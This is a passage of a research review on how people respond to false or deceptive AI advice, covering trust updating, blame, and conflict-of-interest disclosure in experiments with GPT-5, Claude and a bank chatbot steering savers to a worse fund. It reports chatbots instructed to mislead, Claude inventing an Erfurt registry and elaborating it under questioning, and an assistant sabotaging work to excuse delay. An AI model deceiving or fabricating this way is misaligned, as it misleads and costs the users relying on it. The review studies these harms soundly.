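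*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) studied AI advice that was false but not shown to be a lie. Nobody instructed the model to deceive, and nothing suggests that it had the right answers and withheld them. In five experiments, 3,132 participants could answer or decline to answer difficult questions that the AI would get wrong. The questions were about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek* ("Wrong AI advice made people three times less accurate") identifies the model as Step 3.5 Flash, from the Chinese company StepFun.

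Access to the AI reduced accuracy from 27% to 9% and raised average confidence from 30% to 76%, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. In one experiment, the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 44% to 3%. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so they should have answered only when more than 50% sure. Participants with money at stake consulted the AI less and overruled it more often, but they were still less accurate than people without access to the AI.

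The experiments had to use questions the AI would get wrong, so they included almost no true advice to compare with the false advice. They therefore cannot measure how well people tell the two apart. They do show that an AI's wrong answer can stop people from recognizing that they don't know the answer, which would otherwise be a reason to look for another source. A lie could just as easily have this effect.

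### Signs of lying that AI text may lack

Human liars sometimes hesitate, or give few details because they have to invent each one and remember it afterwards. These signs are unreliable, which is one reason people judge honesty only slightly better than chance. An AI's lies may lack even these signs. A language model produces a false sentence by the same process as a true one, so a lie need not take longer to write or contain less detail. Many chat systems would also hide any hesitation. In the conspiracy experiments, for example, each reply appeared on the screen all at once.

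Some direct evidence suggests that false AI text looks much like true AI text. Danry and colleagues compared the honest and deceptive explanations for their 28 headlines on length, sentiment, reading level and subjectivity, and found no significant differences. The sample was small, however, and they had already filtered out poorer texts. The conspiracy experiments also suggest a similarity, since participants rated the misleading AI as more informative. In one case, Claude invented a monastery registry in Erfurt and added detail to the lie when questioned.

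Evidence that human liars reveal more in a text chat is weaker. The human advisers in the experiment with GPT-5 seemed less persuasive when they were lying than when they were honestly mistaken. They may have sounded doubtful or run out of arguments for a position they rejected.

The idea that AI lies are hard to detect because they lack the usual signs of lying remains conjecture. None of these researchers added hesitations to an AI's lies, or removed them from a person's, to see whether detection changed. Text also hides a human liar's voice and face, so any disadvantage in judging AI should be smaller when the human adviser also communicates by text than when they speak face to face.

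An AI's lies differ in content from its true statements. In the experiment with standard GPT-4o, an automated fact-checker gave the AI's claims an average accuracy score of 67.5 out of 100 when it argued for conspiracy theories and 87.0 when it argued against them. A listener who checked each claim could often have told the two apart, but tone and fluency were much less useful clues.

### When the truth has an advantage

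True advice can have a large advantage even if nobody detects a lie. On a question with two answers, suppose that a share k of listeners know the right answer and stick to it, while the rest follow the adviser with probability f whether the advice is true or false. The follow rates are then

true advice: k + (1 − k)f

false advice: (1 − k)f

and the truth advantage is k. A more persuasive adviser has a higher f and misleads more people, but the truth advantage stays the same.

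This accounts for much of the difference between the quiz and the conspiracy experiments. In the quiz, k was about 0.40, judging by the people who took it alone and assuming that those who did not know an answer guessed. That is close to Claude's truth advantage of 43 points. In the conspiracy experiments, the researchers selected people who were unsure, so k was near zero, and there was no consistent truth advantage. The physicians fall between these cases. They followed harmful steering less often than correct steering (49% versus 83%), so their knowledge evidently helped them reject some bad advice, even though almost none of them suspected the adviser.

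The model fails when a persuasive adviser talks people out of what they know, as GPT-5 often did in the final discussions that Jones and colleagues studied. They found a smaller truth advantage with GPT-5 than with human advisers. If that difference is real, knowing the answer protects people less against an AI than against an ordinary person.

Beginners have less knowledge to check advice against. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested 111 novice medical students and found that misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct explanations brought no significant improvement. This gives no sign that true explanations influenced the students more than false ones, though it doesn't prove that false ones had the larger effect.

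The fund experiment at the University of Bayreuth comes closest to the saver's problem. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports that an AI increased the share of people choosing the better of two index funds by over 20 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and reduced it by almost 30 when it promoted the worse one. The more people would have chosen the better fund anyway, the fewer an honest adviser can help and the more a dishonest one can mislead. A saver who is unsure about the fees has little protection against false claims about them until someone checks. In the conspiracy experiments, too, undoing the false beliefs required a point-by-point check of the AI's claims, and the same kind of check did not undo well-founded beliefs.

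## Whether people stop following an adviser that has misled them

Experiments suggest that people trust an AI less after it has misled them, provided they see the correct answers. Without that feedback, many keep following it. A saver who buys Fund B because a chatbot called it cheaper, for example, may later see the fees on a statement and realise that the chatbot was wrong. If savers then stop trusting the chatbot, this limits how much each of them can lose to its lies.

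### Four wrong answers in a row

Before comparing GPT-5 with human advisers, Jones and colleagues ran three experiments with undergraduates in which the adviser was always GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model. As in the later comparison, the first four discussions established the AI's track record, and the fifth was the main test. In the first four, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never, depending on the participant's group. The 123 participants in the first experiment saw the correct answer after each discussion, and the 128 in the second never did.

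In both experiments, the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about, and the AI's position was true about half the time. The table shows how often participants ended up agreeing with that position.

| AI's record in the first four discussions | Followed it in the fifth, with feedback | Followed it in the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 95% | 90% |
| Right half of the time | 80% | 88% |
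| Wrong every time | 61% | 89% |

With feedback, people relied less on an AI with a worse record. But 61% still followed one that they had just seen get four questions wrong, well above the roughly 40% who would have switched answers by chance on such uncertain questions. Among people who disagreed with the always-wrong AI, the share who switched to its answer had fallen from 56% in the first discussion to 35% in the fourth. The share rose again in the fifth, probably because participants were less sure of their own answer. Without feedback, the AI's record made no difference to how much people relied on it.

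These two experiments took place at different times, so differences between the two groups of students could have affected the comparison. The third experiment, with 420 students, avoided that problem by assigning feedback at random. It was also a harder test for the AI, because the last question was now the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). Anyone who followed the AI therefore gave up a right answer for a wrong one. About half of the participants had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint, which was labeled as coming from an AI assistant and named one answer as correct.

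| Form of advice | Feedback | Followed the last false claim after four right answers | Followed it after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, a bad record cut the AI's success rate in conversations from 67% to 21%, which was not significantly higher than the 3% of people expected to switch by chance (p = 0.07). Without feedback, the AI did slightly better after a bad record than after a good one, but not significantly.

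However, after giving four right answers, the AI talked 67% of people out of a correct answer if they had received feedback, but only 38% if they had not. Feedback therefore makes people more vulnerable to an adviser that tells the truth until it can gain by lying, such as a chatbot that answers a saver's small questions accurately and then recommends Fund B. The feedback also showed participants their own mistakes, because the researchers had chosen the first four questions so that each participant's confident answers were wrong on two of them. Someone who has just been wrong twice, while the AI has been right four times, has good reason to defer to it.

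Conversations were more persuasive than hints overall (42% compared with 17%). The AI's record also seems to matter more in conversation when the effect is measured in percentage points. But a good record multiplied the odds of success by about 8 in conversations with feedback and by about 5 with hints, a difference that was not significant. People may have learned how reliable the AI's answers were, as they would with a weather forecast, and been swayed separately by its arguments. The evidence that conversations built any further trust is weak. When Jones and colleagues measured changes in confidence instead of final answers, the AI's record mattered more in conversation, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.049).

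### How much trust four falsehoods should cost

It may look like a failure to learn when 61% of people follow an adviser that has just been wrong four times. Whether it is one depends on how much they trusted the adviser at the start. A simple way to model this is to treat trust as a tally of past answers, which statisticians call a beta distribution. Suppose a listener's initial trust is worth *a* true answers and *b* false ones. After seeing *t* more true answers and *f* more false ones, the share of the adviser's answers that the listener should expect to be true is

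(a + t) / (a + b + t + f)

The table applies this to two listeners who both start out expecting 80% of the answers to be true. One listener's trust is as strong as if they had already heard 8 true answers and 2 false ones, and the other's as if they had heard 4 true answers and 1 false one.

| What the listener then sees | Trust worth 8 true, 2 false | Trust worth 4 true, 1 false |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 80% |
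| Four true answers | 86% | 89% |
| Two true, two false | 71% | 67% |
| Four false answers | 57% | 44% |

After four falsehoods, the listener with the longer tally still expects the adviser to be right more often than not, and should follow it on any question where they have no view. The other listener should choose the opposite of what it recommends. Both have updated correctly on the same evidence. The expected share of correct answers drops below one half only after more than *a* − *b* falsehoods in a row, which means more than six for the first listener and more than three for the second. A student who has used ChatGPT for a year might start with trust equivalent to far more than ten past answers.

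By the earlier rule, a listener who has a view should switch only if they trust the adviser more than their own answer. In the first experiment, participants' average confidence on the last question was 21% on a scale where zero meant a pure guess, which corresponds to about a 60% chance of being right. Trust in the adviser was 57%, so the average participant should narrowly have kept their own answer and the less confident ones should have switched. The group's split is therefore unsurprising.

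Several findings suggest that people start with a lot of trust. GPT-5 succeeded in the first discussions, before it had any record. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is then lost, rather than being built up. People are optimistic about other advisers too. Leong and Zaki's *Unrealistic Optimism in Advice Taking* reports three studies in which participants watched advisers predict a stock's performance. Despite repeated feedback, participants overrated the advisers' accuracy and bet on their predictions more than their records justified. A model in which people begin with optimistic expectations closely matched their decisions. In research on automated systems, *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) found that people's initial tendency to trust and the system's actual reliability both still predicted how much they trusted it after 40 trials.

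The tally may overstate the listener's trust because it gives a falsehood no more weight than a true answer. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, fitted a version of this model to 39 people who worked with four simulated drones that sometimes missed threats or raised false alarms. The model predicted most people's trust well, but failures generally affected trust more than successes did. If each falsehood counted double, the listener whose initial trust was worth 8 and 2 would expect only 44% of answers to be true after four falsehoods. High initial trust is not universal, since four of the 39 participants hardly trusted the drones at any point. People can also rely on advisers too little. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, which reports an experiment with 46 participants, found that people gave advice less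 weight than was optimal under a Bayesian model, even when the adviser was more competent than they were.

More seriously, the tally treats falsehoods as honest mistakes that occur at a steady rate. Suppose the listener with trust worth 8 and 2 also allows a 1% chance that the adviser always lies. An ordinary adviser would produce four falsehoods in a row about 0.7% of the time, and a liar always would. After four falsehoods, the listener should think it 59% likely that the adviser is a liar and expect only 23% of its answers to be true. Strong initial trust therefore justifies following the adviser only if the listener has all but ruled out deliberate deception, which is roughly what people do according to truth-default theory.

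Participants had not ruled out deception by the end of the first experiment. Those whose AI had been wrong in all four early discussions rated the chance that it had made honest errors at 5.7 out of 7, and the chance that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers at 5.9. They rated the AI as unreliable (2.5 out of 7). They gave these ratings after the fifth discussion and its feedback, so they may have trusted the AI more when they decided whether to follow it in that discussion. Or they may have distrusted it in general but found its latest argument convincing. The third experiment offers some support for the second explanation, because people who had seen four wrong answers followed the AI's next false claim more often when it came with a conversation than as a bare hint (21% vs. 6%).

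### Learning without feedback

People who never see the correct answers can still compare an adviser's answers with their own. Suppose an adviser is right with probability *q*, and the listener's own confident answers are right with probability *r*. If there are two possible answers and their mistakes are unrelated, the two agree with probability

rq + (1 − r)(1 − q)

If *r* is 0.9, an adviser that is always right agrees with the listener 90% of the time and one that is always wrong agrees 10% of the time, so the listener can soon tell them apart. But if *r* is 0.5, every adviser agrees half the time, however accurate it is.

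In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, *r* was 0.5 by design. Each participant answered two of the first four questions correctly and was highly confident in all four answers. Every adviser therefore agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice, whether it was always right or always wrong. Pescetelli and Yeung had proposed, in *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation*, that people judge advisers by how often the advice matches answers they already feel confident about. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their design may have blocked this way of learning. Their results without feedback therefore leave open whether people can sometimes learn from experience alone, but they do apply to someone who knows nothing about the subject, such as a saver with no idea what either fund charges, who has no reliable answers to compare with the adviser's.

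The form of the advice also affects how easily people can recognize a bad adviser. Jones and colleagues discuss an older experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which people estimated the dates of historical events and learned, without feedback, how good their advisers were. If an adviser dates the US constitution to 1450, people can see that the adviser knows little. A wrong answer to a question with only two options reveals much less about the adviser's knowledge, and an AI can give plausible reasons for it.

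Participants without feedback could still judge the AI's claims by the quality of its arguments, and to some extent they did. In the early conversations of the third experiment, they gave in to 81% of the true claims that contradicted their answer but only 48% of the false ones. With one-line hints there was no such difference (25% and 32%), so the quality of the arguments seems to have helped people recognise the false claims. Yet the people who had resisted several false claims were no less likely to follow the AI in the last discussion. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable. Similarly, someone who rejects a chatbot's strange claim about one fund may still believe its claim about the next.

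In the quiz with Claude, by contrast, people became harder for the AI to persuade, even though *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* mentions no feedback between questions. At first, people followed Claude's advice at a rate about 13 percentage points higher than that for human persuaders. Claude's rate then fell by about 1 point per question while the humans' rate did not change, so the gap was roughly 4 points by the tenth question. DeepSeek lost influence at a similar pace in the follow-up study.

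Most of Claude's decline came from its false advice. The follow rate fell by 1.6 points per question for false answers and by 0.5 points for true ones, though the fall for true answers could be due to chance. Claude's lead on false answers averaged 10 points, so this decline implies a lead of about 17 points on the first question and 3 on the last. Quiz takers seem to have become better at rejecting Claude's false claims. A mere loss of trust should have reduced how often they followed its true and false advice by similar amounts.

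Resisting a false claim from Claude may have made quiz takers more wary of its advice. After they had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, the rate at which they followed its advice fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference (60.0% and 59.1%). This analysis was exploratory, and people who resist a false claim may be more sceptical or better informed than others, though that should also be true of those who resisted a human.

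The quiz takers may have learned something without feedback, when the students did not, partly because they knew more about the questions, so a disagreement with Claude gave them some reason to doubt it. They also had ten questions to learn from, and money at stake. Or they may have grown tired of Claude's style. The researchers had a newer Claude model count repetitive phrases and sentence patterns, and it found about five per conversation for Claude and three for the human persuaders.

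### Why an AI's record counted for more than a person's

When people did receive feedback, they also reacted more strongly to an AI's track record than to a human's. In the experiment that compared GPT-5 with human advisers, the adviser had been right in either two or all four of the early discussions.

| Adviser | Followed in the fifth discussion after a half-right record | Followed after a perfect record |
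|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55% | 90% |
| Human | 45% | 51% |

The 35-point difference for GPT-5 was clearly significant, unlike the 6-point difference for humans. The gap between the two differences was also significant (p = 0.002). GPT-5 that had been right half the time was about as persuasive as a human who had always been right.

The 55% and 90% figures for GPT-5 come from separate groups of people, so they do not show that trust in it rose. A better baseline is the first discussion in the half-right groups, when participants had no record to judge by and the adviser's position could be either true or false. GPT-5 persuaded 74% of the people who disagreed with it there, and human advisers persuaded 50%. Compared with this baseline, a perfect record seems to have helped GPT-5 somewhat and a half-right record seems to have hurt it, while neither record made much difference for human advisers.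 The evidence that a perfect record helped GPT-5 is fairly weak, because the gain was just significant in one analysis (p = 0.04) but not in another (p = 0.10).

Jones and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that people expect machines to behave more consistently than humans, and so treat an AI's past answers as a better guide to its next one. For this they cite *Maybe She'll Say Yes*, in which Lapidow and Denison studied how preschoolers reason about causes that do not always have the same effect, a subject far removed from chatbot advice. About half of the participants with a human adviser thought it was an AI, so if expectations about machines explained GPT-5's 35-point difference, the human advisers should have shown about half of it, or 17 to 18 points. The observed difference was only 6 points, but with 123 people in the two groups, the margin of error runs from about −12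 to +24 points, so the data cannot rule this explanation out.

The second explanation is that the human advisers explained correct answers so badly that participants gave them little credit for being right. One defended a true claim about a balloon in an accelerating car by saying that helium "makes it defy gravity". A listener who learns that such an adviser was right may well put it down to luck. Participants' ratings fit this account. They rated human advisers with perfect records as wrong less often than those with half-right records (2.8 compared with 4.0 on a seven-point scale), so they had noticed the difference. The ratings for GPT-5 were similar (2.4 and 4.0). But a perfect record raised GPT-5's reliability rating from 4.0 to 5.4, and a human's only from 3.8 to 4.3.

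This second explanation has more evidence behind it, though nobody has tested either directly. Researchers could test this by having human advisers pass on GPT-5's explanations as their own. If the advisers' records then began to affect how much people trusted them, their own poor explanations would be the likely reason their records hadn't mattered before. In that case, a knowledgeable professional should gain and lose trust much as GPT-5 did.

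People seem to hold errors against a human adviser they regard as an expert. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan their courses with a simulated academic adviser, who in some groups failed to notice that one of the chosen courses was invalid. Participants in those groups trusted the adviser less and were less willing to return, even though the adviser or an AI assistant always corrected the mistake before the schedule was final.

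## Whether people blame AI and human liars differently

People who find out that an adviser has lied to them can stop following its advice, but they can also blame the adviser, complain, demand compensation or warn others. A human financial adviser who lies about fees risks all of this, which is a reason to be honest. A chatbot has no career to lose, so whom people blame matters as well as how much they blame them. Blame can deter a chatbot's lies only if it reaches someone who can change the chatbot, such as the bank that wrote its instructions.

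### Whether a machine can lie

Philosophers dispute whether a machine can have the beliefs and intentions that the traditional definition of lying requires. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) surveyed 333 people in the United States to test whether ordinary people share these doubts.

Each participant read one of four versions of a story about Ken, a receptionist at a London hotel. Ken is either an experienced employee or "an advanced robot driven by artificial intelligence". A guest asks to speak to the manager. Ken thinks she is in her office and does not want to be disturbed, so he tells the guest that she is not in the hotel. In two versions she is in her office, so the statement is false. In the other two she has gone out without Ken's knowledge, so it is true. The table shows how many participants answered yes to each question. The figures in the last two rows come from the paper's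 regression coefficients.

| | False statement, human | False statement, robot | True statement, human | True statement, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did Ken lie? | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| Did Ken intend to deceive the guest? | 83% | 85% | 97% | 78% |
| Did Ken actually deceive the guest? | 98% | 97% | 16% | 18% |

Participants were equally willing to say that the human and the robot had lied when the statement was false. Most also called the accidentally true statement a lie, which fits the traditional definition of lying. When the statement turned out to be true, participants were less likely to see an intention to deceive in the robot than in the human, which was the only clear difference between the two. They blamed the robot and the human about equally whether the statement was true or false, and blamed each more when it was false.

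However, the story makes these judgments easy because it states what Ken thinks and describes the robot as able to make its own decisions, which settles much of what philosophers dispute. The lie is also minor, and Kneer asked only about Ken, so participants could not blame the hotel.

### Blame for a person, a robot and a company

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, compared how much people blamed a person, a robot and a company for pollution rather than for lying. Their 513 participants read about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a robot or a subcontracting company. The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and whether people fell ill.

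Blame depended far more on whether the agent knew about the pollution than on whether it was a company, an employee or a robot. Knowledge accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained, and the type of agent for about 4%. Participants blamed the company about as much as the employee. When people fell ill, they blamed the robot less than the company or the employee. Strangely, they also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, although the difference was only just significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it did not (p = 0.078).

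Stuart and Kneer suggest that serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible. They asked only about Jarvis, so their results cannot show whether people shifted the blame to someone else.

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, asked 307 people from the United States, Japan and Germany how morally responsible a pilot and a general were for an attack. In the story, the general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, and the pilot, either a human or an AI, bombs surrendering soldiers. Participants held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. They held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI, by 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations. The average for the pilot and general together did not differ significantly between the human and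 AI versions, so some of the responsibility seems to have moved from the machine to the person who deployed it.

People blamed the general less for an AI pilot's crime than they blamed a human pilot for his own, so not all of the blame passed to the general. Kneer and Christen warn that people with dubious motives could use AI to avoid part of the blame for what they do. A bank might also avoid some blame by replacing its salespeople with a chatbot, if customers blamed the chatbot for some of its lies.

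In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a user who told an AI to generate money, and the AI did so by hacking bank accounts. They blamed the AI more than the user. When explaining their answers, 26% mentioned intent or foreseeability and 20% mentioned the AI's autonomy. By the same reasoning, people might blame a bank less for telling a chatbot to sell as much as possible than for scripting its lies, even if customers lose the same amount.

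People who blame an AI do not always blame the organisation behind it as well. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes earlier research in which people read about AI failures based on publicised cases. When a failure involved a moral violation, they judged the AI's conduct more wrong, but not the conduct of the organisation, programmers or users involved.

### Excusing a robot and blaming its owner

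Whether people hold anyone besides the machine responsible may depend on who seems to gain from the deception. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, gave each of 498 people one of three stories about a robot. In one, a robot carer tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband will be home soon. In another, a cleaning robot in a rented house secretly films a guest. In the third, a shop robot complains that carrying a couch will leave it sore, though it has no feelings.

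| Type of deception | Called the robot deceptive | Average approval (−100 to 100) | Said nobody else was deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement about the world (Maria's husband) | 55% | 23 | 79% |
| Hidden ability (filming) | 73% | −75 | 20% |
| Feelings the robot lacks (soreness) | 55% | −39 | 75% |

On average, participants approved of the lie to Maria. When asked how they would justify it, most mentioned preventing harm or sparing her feelings. Ten of 169 said that nothing could justify it, compared with 58 of 161 for the secret filming. The filming was also the only case in which most participants accused somebody besides the robot. For the filming, 111 participants named the owner or manager of the house and 16 named the programmer or creator, although the paper's abstract traces the deception to the robot's designers.

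These differences may have little to do with the type of deception, because the lie to Maria was kind, while the filming invaded a guest's privacy and probably served the owner. Rosero and colleagues did not include a human carer or cleaner, so their results cannot show whether people excuse a kind lie more readily from a robot than from a person. A chatbot that lies about fees to earn the bank a commission is more like the secret filming than the lie to Maria, because a hidden party profits at the customer's expense. If the comparison holds, customers who learn about the commission will probably blame the bank.

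The open answers also qualify Kneer's finding that people readily regard a robot as a liar. In the story about the sore robot, 46 of 166 participants referred to its programming or said that a robot cannot deceive, compared with only 14 in the story about Maria.

### Whether one AI's misconduct counts against others

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) tested whether one AI's wrongdoing makes people suspicious of other AIs more than one person's wrongdoing makes them suspicious of other people. In two experiments, with 720 and 684 participants, people read about an assistant at a company with an important deadline. The assistant either followed standard procedure or deliberately downloaded malicious software so that the damage would be an excuse for falling behind. That excuse would deceive the employer, but the story contains no false statement, so this was not a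 lie in the usual sense.

Participants then rated how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to act immorally in various ways. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Who was rated | After normal conduct | After sabotage | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | The chatbot assistant | 2.63 | 4.53 | 1.90 |
| | Chatbot assistants in general | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
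| | The human assistant | 2.67 | 5.30 | 2.63 |
| | Human assistants in general | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| Second | The AI assistant | 2.38 | 5.17 | 2.79 |
| | AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| | The human assistant | 2.70 | 5.58 | 2.88 |
| | Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

In the first experiment, the sabotage damaged the reputation of both groups, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.07). In the second, it damaged the reputation of AIs in general but not humans in general. This difference was significant, but it explained only about 4% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. Manoli and colleagues call it a double standard. Between the experiments, they named the assistant, widened the groups and began asking every participant about both groups, so they cannot say which change mattered.

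The double standard is also milder than it sounds, because participants still rated AIs as less likely to act immorally than humans (3.61 compared with 4.15) after reading about the AI's sabotage. They already thought badly of humans in general, so reading about one human's sabotage gave them little reason to change their minds.

These moral ratings do not show whether people would follow other advisers less. Manoli and colleagues cite research by Longoni and colleagues that comes closer to false advice. In 13 experiments about government welfare programmes, an AI's wrong decision affected people's opinion of other AI systems more than a person's wrong decision affected their opinion of other people.

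Some of this spread of distrust is reasonable. The same chatbot may advise millions of people, so a lie to one saver is good evidence of what it would tell another in the same position. A human adviser's lie is much weaker evidence of what a colleague would say. A chatbot's lie is also weaker evidence about a chatbot from a different company with different instructions. If savers distrust all chatbots after one has lied, honest companies bear some of the consequences of a competitor's dishonesty, and the competitor has less reason to stop.

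### Paying to punish and accepting apologies

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) let participants give up some of their own money to punish real people who had behaved selfishly or generously, whereas blaming someone in a questionnaire costs nothing. Those people had received advice from an AI, from a human or not at all before deciding how to behave.

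Participants punished selfish people less if those people had followed advice to be selfish, and more if they had ignored advice to be generous. Participants considered selfish people more responsible when the advice to be selfish came from an AI, but did not punish them more. So following an AI's advice seems to be about as good an excuse as following a human's when money is at stake.

However, the people punished were those who took the advice, not the adviser, and the advice was selfish rather than false. The finding applies most directly to people who pass a chatbot's falsehoods on to others. Leib and colleagues give the example of an attorney who relied on AI tools and submitted false information to a court. A judge then recommended a $15,000 fine.

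*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) found that no strategy for regaining trust fully restored people's view of a robot's ability or integrity after three violations of trust. By then, apologising, explaining and promising to do better worked about equally well, and denying wrongdoing worked worst. These results concern violations of trust by robots, so they do not show whether people would forgive a human liar sooner.

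*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) sets out an objection some philosophers would make, that a chatbot cannot apologise because an apology requires beliefs and intentions, which a chatbot arguably lacks. Many people would probably not be troubled by this, since Kneer's participants readily attributed an intention to deceive to a robot. A saver has a more practical reason to doubt the apology. A person who apologises and then lies again usually loses more reputation than before, but a chatbot with unchanged instructions may tell the next saver the same lie. An apology from the bank, together with new instructions for the chatbot, would be better evidence that the lying had stopped.

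### People who were themselves misled

Most of these judgments come from people who read a short story and lost nothing, but an older experiment shows how people react when a machine costs them money. In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues had 40 students each spend 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot secretly controlled by a researcher. Students had to find at least seven objects in a room to win $20. All of them did, but Robovie told each of them that they had found only five.

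The University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) reports that most students in an experiment argued with a robot named Robovie, and some accused it of lying or cheating. In interviews, 65% said Robovie was at least partly to blame. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* reports that the students held it less accountable than a human but more accountable than a vending machine.

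The students had found the objects themselves, so they had good reason to reject the robot's count. People who receive false advice often cannot check it this way, and they cannot blame an adviser for a lie they have not noticed. Most of the physicians whom an AI steered into harmful decisions reported nothing unusual about it.

Even people who learn that advice was false may not know whether it was a lie. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who had seen an AI give four wrong answers thought it was about as likely to have made honest errors as to have been instructed to mislead. Kneer's participants didn't have this doubt, because the story told them what Ken was thinking. Blame for the pollution depended mainly on what Jarvis knew, so real victims who are unsure what an AI adviser knew will probably blame it less than readers of these stories do.

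In *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States who said they had received deceptive answers. About 50% held ChatGPT's designers or creators responsible, 21% ChatGPT itself and 10% users. But the survey defined deception broadly. The most common complaints were about oversimplified answers (54%) and outdated ones (42%), which need not involve lying.

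Most of these people kept using the product despite blaming its maker. After a deceptive answer, 54% continued to use ChatGPT, 39% used it less and 7% stopped. The survey probably understates how many people leave, because it included only those who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months. Still, a company may keep most of its customers even if it receives most of the blame when its chatbot misleads people.

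## Which safeguards reduce the harm of false AI advice

Safeguards aim to stop false advice from misleading people or to undo its effect soon afterwards. In experiments so far, disclosing the adviser's interests or warning people that AI makes mistakes did little. Correcting specific claims, pointing out specific tricks and making the adviser more honest worked better.

### Disclosing a conflict of interest

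In their index-fund experiment, Greubel and colleagues tested whether savers are safer with a bank's chatbot after learning that the bank could profit from their choice. The experiment had 3,700 participants, including those who played advisers and banks.

Investors received 100 points in each of six periods and first chose a fixed amount, between 15 and 100 points, to pay into an index fund every period. Then they saw the fees of two funds that tracked the same invented share index. One fund took 2 points from each payment and 9% of the final value, while the other took 6 points and 3%. An investor who paid in x points per period ended up with

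(x − payment fee) × (1 − final fee) × G

where G depends only on how the index moved and is the same for both funds. The better fund therefore depends on x alone, whatever the market does and however the investor feels about risk. At 45 points, the first two terms multiply to 39.1 for the fund with the 9% fee and 37.8 for the other. At 100 points, they multiply to 89.2 and 91.2. The funds break even at just under 67 points.

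Some investors chose a fund alone, while others first consulted a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which had information on the fees and the amount invested. A random draw decided which fund the chatbot had to promote. When Greubel and colleagues asked the model only to name the better fund, it was right 99% of the time, so it could probably identify when it was promoting the worse one.

In one version, investors learned that the chatbot came from their bank, and that a participant playing the bank would receive a bonus that depended on the investor's choice. Other investors consulted human advisers, who earned a commission if the investor chose the fund they had to promote. These investors also knew that a bonus depended on their choice. The table shows how many investors chose the better fund.

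| Adviser | When the adviser promoted the better fund | When the adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 64% |
| Chatbot, no interest disclosed | 87% | 34% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90% | 35% |
| Ordinary participant, interest disclosed | 80% | 49% |
| Financial professional, interest disclosed | 82% | 38% |

Disclosure made almost no difference, although Greubel and colleagues had expected it to make investors more sceptical. Within the margin of error, it could have increased correct choices by up to about 9 percentage points when the chatbot promoted the worse fund. That is less than a third of the 29-point drop in correct choices that the chatbot caused without disclosure.

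However, the disclosure left out which fund would earn the bank its bonus, so investors could not tell which way the chatbot might be biased. Naming a bank may also have made the chatbot seem more expert, which could have offset any suspicion. The experiment cannot show whether disclosure works better against human advisers, because every investor with a human adviser knew about the bonus.

Replacing the chatbot with a professional would not clearly have helped either, because the professionals misled investors almost as often as the chatbots, and the difference was not statistically significant. Only 200 investors had a professional adviser, so this part of the experiment was exploratory.

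Financial knowledge gave little protection. Investors who paid in 67 points or more tended to score higher on financial literacy. Without advice, 88% of them chose the better fund, compared with 48% when a chatbot promoted the worse one. Some of these investors may have chosen correctly by following a rule of thumb, such as picking the lower percentage fee, and people who rely on a simple rule may be easy to talk out of the right choice.

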